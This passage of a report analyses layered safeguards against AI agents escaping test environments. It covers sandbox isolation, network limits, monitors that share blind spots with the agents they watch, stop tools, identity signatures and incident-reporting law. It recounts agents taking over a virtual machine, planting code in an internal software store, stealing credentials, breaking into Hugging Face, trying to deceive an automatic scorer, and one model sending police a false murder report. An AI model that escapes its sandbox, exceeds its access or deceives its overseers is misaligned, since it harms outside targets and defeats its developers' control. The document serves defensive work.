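This was one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result held for all software. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shared weaknesses may well be a worse problem with AI agents. The million tests were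 random, but a persistent agent keeps trying until something works, so it tends to find whatever weakness the layers share.

It is also hard to prove that layers are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. If a company claims that two layers each miss one attack in a thousand, and so together miss one in a million, it would need millions of realistic attacks to check the combined rate.

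The developer and a willing target could feasibly run a rougher test, in which both of their defences face the same 200 simulated attacks. With the miss rates in the example, both would miss about 4 attacks if their failures were independent, but about 12 if they had the shared weakness. The test would reveal only the weaknesses that the simulated attacks exploited, but it is better than multiplying miss rates that the companies measured separately.

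### Likely common causes

In July 2026 the most important common cause was OpenAI's internal software store, which sandboxes that should have been separate could all reach. In early July OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the paths that agents had abused, but agents could still reach the store and found new flaws in it. According to OpenAI, an agent also planted its own software in the store under the name of a trusted package, so any later test that requested the package could have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no sign that this happened. It removed the store from that research environment only after tracing the break-in to its agents. When a shared service fails this badly, repairing the flaw does not solve the larger problem that every sandbox depends on the service.

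Monitors may also share the blind spots of the agents they watch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that language models gave in multiple-choice tests. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture.

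Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A monitor might similarly accept an agent's bad excuse because it would have reasoned the same way. The study used exam questions, which are very different from records of an attack, so its figures don't show how often monitors would make this mistake.

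Buying a monitor from another company would probably help, but only to a limited extent. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. A network sensor that does not process language is therefore probably a better complement to a language-model monitor than a second language model.

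The same manipulative text can also mislead different language models. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and allied cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email that tricks an agent monitoring the inbox into downloading malware. If the developer and the target both use models to sort alerts, a message that misleads one model may also mislead the other.

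Stolen credentials can disable several layers at once. When agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July, they gained access to the sensors and other systems. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. At Hugging Face, agents held working credentials for the staff messaging platform by the afternoon of 12 July, so responders who discussed the intrusion on that platform could have revealed their plans to the intruder. Logs, sensors and emergency communications need credentials that the monitored systems do not store.

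Finally, the same people may judge every alert. On 27 June, a sensor worked, but bad advice from the on-call staff cancelled its benefit. OpenAI is now centralising its incident response, which should help staff to connect warnings that separate teams would each have dismissed. But a mistake by the central team can then defeat every monitor that reports to it. A sensible compromise is to send all alerts to one place but let any of several teams pause a run on its own authority. Someone who did not make the original decision should have to agree before the run restarts.

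### The layers from the inside out

Each layer relies on an assumption, and an agent or an ordinary mistake can make that assumption false. Several of these assumptions failed in the summer of 2026.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it assumes | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Developer or outside evaluator | The agent can't take over the machine that holds its sandbox | An agent did so on 9 July |
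| Network limits | Developer, sometimes with a cloud host | No permitted service will pass traffic on | The software store did |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Developer | The monitor is on and can understand the agent | It was off |
| Infrastructure alerts | Developer's security team | Staff understand what an alert means | They misjudged the alert of 27 June |
| A way to stop runs | Developer | The list of running models is complete | OpenAI overlooked one version until 29 July |
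| Intermediaries | Cloud hosts, registries, storage services | Abuse looks different from a customer's normal work | Agents worked from a customer's program for four days |
| Target defences | Target | Somebody responds before the serious harm | Hugging Face responded after agents had administrator access |

OpenAI's plan of action, published in August, covers the five inner layers. For isolation, OpenAI now requires risky code to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This is a stronger barrier than the containers OpenAI also used, which share their host's operating system. But a virtual machine is not enough by itself, since an agent took one over on 9 July. The agents that broke out on 19 July used a publicly known flaw in the operating system, so installing security updates promptly matters as much for isolation as it does at the target.

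OpenAI plans two separate sets of network controls around the virtual machine, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding group of servers. Each is meant to stop a risky run from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Additional controls are meant to stop a run from changing its own network limits. This is a good design if the two sets are separate, but OpenAI has not published whether they use different administrator accounts. If one stolen account could change both, they would count as a single layer.

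Monitoring of the agents' reasoning and actions has to work when isolation or network limits fail, as OpenAI's did during the September escape. Infrastructure alerts have to work when the agent's reasoning is misleading or unreadable. OpenAI's plan includes separate systems to detect break-ins, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic, none of which depends on reading the agent's reasoning.

The means of stopping a run should not depend on anything the agent might control. On 19 July, agents took over some of the test's machinery, so a stop command sent through it might not have worked. The tool OpenAI introduced in November acts on the machines that run the model. Once the model stopped producing commands, an agent could not take another step, even if it controlled its entire sandbox. Regular drills would show whether the tool stops everything and whether anyone has forgotten a model.

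Intermediaries outside the developer can also remove some of the things that agents rely on. The 14 working Hugging Face tokens that agents shared on 10 July came from a dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Services can search public files for their own leaked tokens and cancel them automatically. A simple search might have missed these 14, because the agent had to reconstruct them, but it would remove many tokens that are easier to find. This safeguard works without anyone noticing the agent, so it doesn't share the monitors' weaknesses. The last layer is the target's own detection and blocking, which should not depend on a warning from the developer.

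Official guidance recommends much the same layers. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the joint guidance calls for isolation, strict limits on agents' access, continuous monitoring and overlapping defences. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, ASD (2026) advised organisations to log agents' actions, monitor agents in real time and have a way to interrupt them.

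The agencies' guidance differs from OpenAI's plan in two ways. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, whereas OpenAI's monitoring of research runs mostly alerts people afterwards. Prior approval would be slow for thousands of agents but reasonable for rare actions such as writing to an outside website. The agencies also want organisations to treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity. Ordinary security teams can handle much of the work, but they also need someone who understands why an agent would leave notes for other agents. OpenAI's security team treated the takeover of the store in early July as a compromised server.

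### Whether an hour is fast enough

Layers can also fail together because they all act too late. OpenAI's process allows about an hour after a monitor's flag. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face secrets, at 04:38, and the first command that an agent ran on the company's servers, at 16:07. OpenAI's process would therefore have been fast enough to prevent the commands. Whether it could have protected the secrets depends on small differences in timing:

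| When a monitor flags the activity | Latest pause | What the pause could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41: agents share working tokens | 10:41 | The whole break-in, with almost 18 hours to spare |
| 11 July, 03:12: an agent makes the malicious file | 04:12 | The upload of the file, 23 minutes later |
| 11 July, 03:42: a half-hourly check finds the file | 04:42 | The first command, but not the first disclosure, 4 minutes earlier |
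| 11 July, 05:04: agents post the stolen secrets on their board | 06:04 | The first command, about 10 hours later |

A check every half hour could have found the file too late, even if everyone had then met their deadlines. Automatic pauses for a few clear violations, such as using a stranger's token, would remove most of the delay. They would also cause more false alarms, but an interrupted test does much less harm than a break-in at another company.

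The table assumes that the monitor recognises the problem, staff make the right decision and the stop command works at once. It also covers only what the developer can prevent. The stolen secrets would still have worked after a pause at 06:04. Only Hugging Face could have replaced them, and it would have needed a warning to do so promptly.

### A channel for warnings

A warning from the target to the developer can fail for the same reasons as any other safeguard. The target may not know whose agent it has seen, the developer may have nobody to receive the warning, or the two companies may have no safe way to compare evidence.

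Better identification of agents could solve part of this problem. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, asks how an organisation should identify the agents on its systems and what information an agent's identity should include. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses and that a conference session on 10 November was due to discuss the next steps. The work is at an early stage and concerns agents inside an enterprise, whereas a target also needs to recognise agents that arrive from outside.

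Developers could add a digital signature to their agents' requests as the requests leave the developer's network, where the agents can't remove it. The signature would identify the developer and give a contact. In May, two months before the break-in, some of OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face through a web service that OpenAI controlled. If those requests had been signed, Hugging Face could have seen that an AI company's agents were using strangers' tokens.

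Signatures would have been much less useful in July. The agents reached Hugging Face through a hijacked program and various public services, and a signature would probably have been lost along the way. Criminals who run their own models would not sign anything. Identification is therefore useful for catching misbehaviour that begins on a monitored route, but a target should never take a missing signature as a sign that no agent is involved.

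A staffed contact at each developer would help with unsigned traffic. After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, it could have asked a handful of developers whether they recognised the activity. A telephone line alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI apparently had not checked its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. The person who answers needs the authority to search the developer's records, including those of internal tests, and to stop a run if something matches.

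The companies can make these searches easier by sharing indicators, which are traces that may appear in both sets of records, such as a file name, an account or a network address. Stolen credentials make good indicators, but sharing them would create another risk, so companies can exchange hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the credential, and nobody can realistically work out a long random credential from its hash. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered their connection by comparing credentials by hand, but software could check hashes against a developer's records within minutes.

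Some enquiries will be mistaken, and attackers may pose as victims to find out what a developer has noticed. Developers could limit what attackers learn by answering only verified organisations and confirming only whether there is a match. If the search is automatic, false enquiries also take little effort to handle. Small targets could go through a national cyber agency or the platform that hosts them, since a volunteer running a small project is unlikely to know whom to call at five AI companies.

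A developer's warning may not reach the target. Anthropic could not reach one of the three organisations that its agents had entered, and messages sent to a dormant website may go unread. For such targets, the host or domain registrar may be the only useful contact. The developer should also avoid sending the warning through any system that the agent has entered. An email or chat message to Hugging Face on 12 July might have reached the agents as well as the staff, so a telephone call would have been safer.

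### What the law requires

Developers can set up these channels voluntarily, but a legal duty would make it riskier for them to stay silent. According to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no broad US rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Once personal data has leaked, breach laws generally require the organisation that held it, which in July was Hugging Face, to notify. These laws make sense when the intruder is a criminal who would never report himself, but they overlook cases where the intruder is an AI agent whose developer has the records and legal staff to report the breach.

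Newer AI laws mostly require developers to inform governments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It also covers models that the public can't use, so an incident in an internal test can count. But the incidents it lists mainly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The July break-in probably would not have qualified, because the agents injured nobody and were trying to deceive an automatic scorer.

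The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but as adopted in 2024, it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that led the July attack was never meant for release, so the reporting requirement may not apply to it.

On 10 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force also told the industry to report out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, and that the company had taken more than two months to tell the police. TRT Haber presents the instruction as binding, but its legal basis is unclear.

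Congress is considering liability as well as reporting. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced in October. The Act would make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. That could well cover internal tests, since a company that tests its agents' hacking knows they may be able to hack. The Act was still a bill on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). It could encourage better safeguards without ensuring that a target hears about a break-in in time.

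Moran's proposed law would require reports sooner than California's does, but seven days is still far too long to protect the target. Reporting to a government department also doesn't get a stolen credential replaced. A more useful rule would require developers to warn an organisation within hours of finding credible evidence that one of their agents had entered its systems. The rule would apply to tests as well as products, and the full report to the government could follow later. Some early warnings would be wrong and would waste the target's time, but that is usually better than leaving a stolen credential in use.

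The rule would also have to cover agents that customers run. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract can settle which company pays the other, but the target needs a warning from whichever company sees the evidence first.
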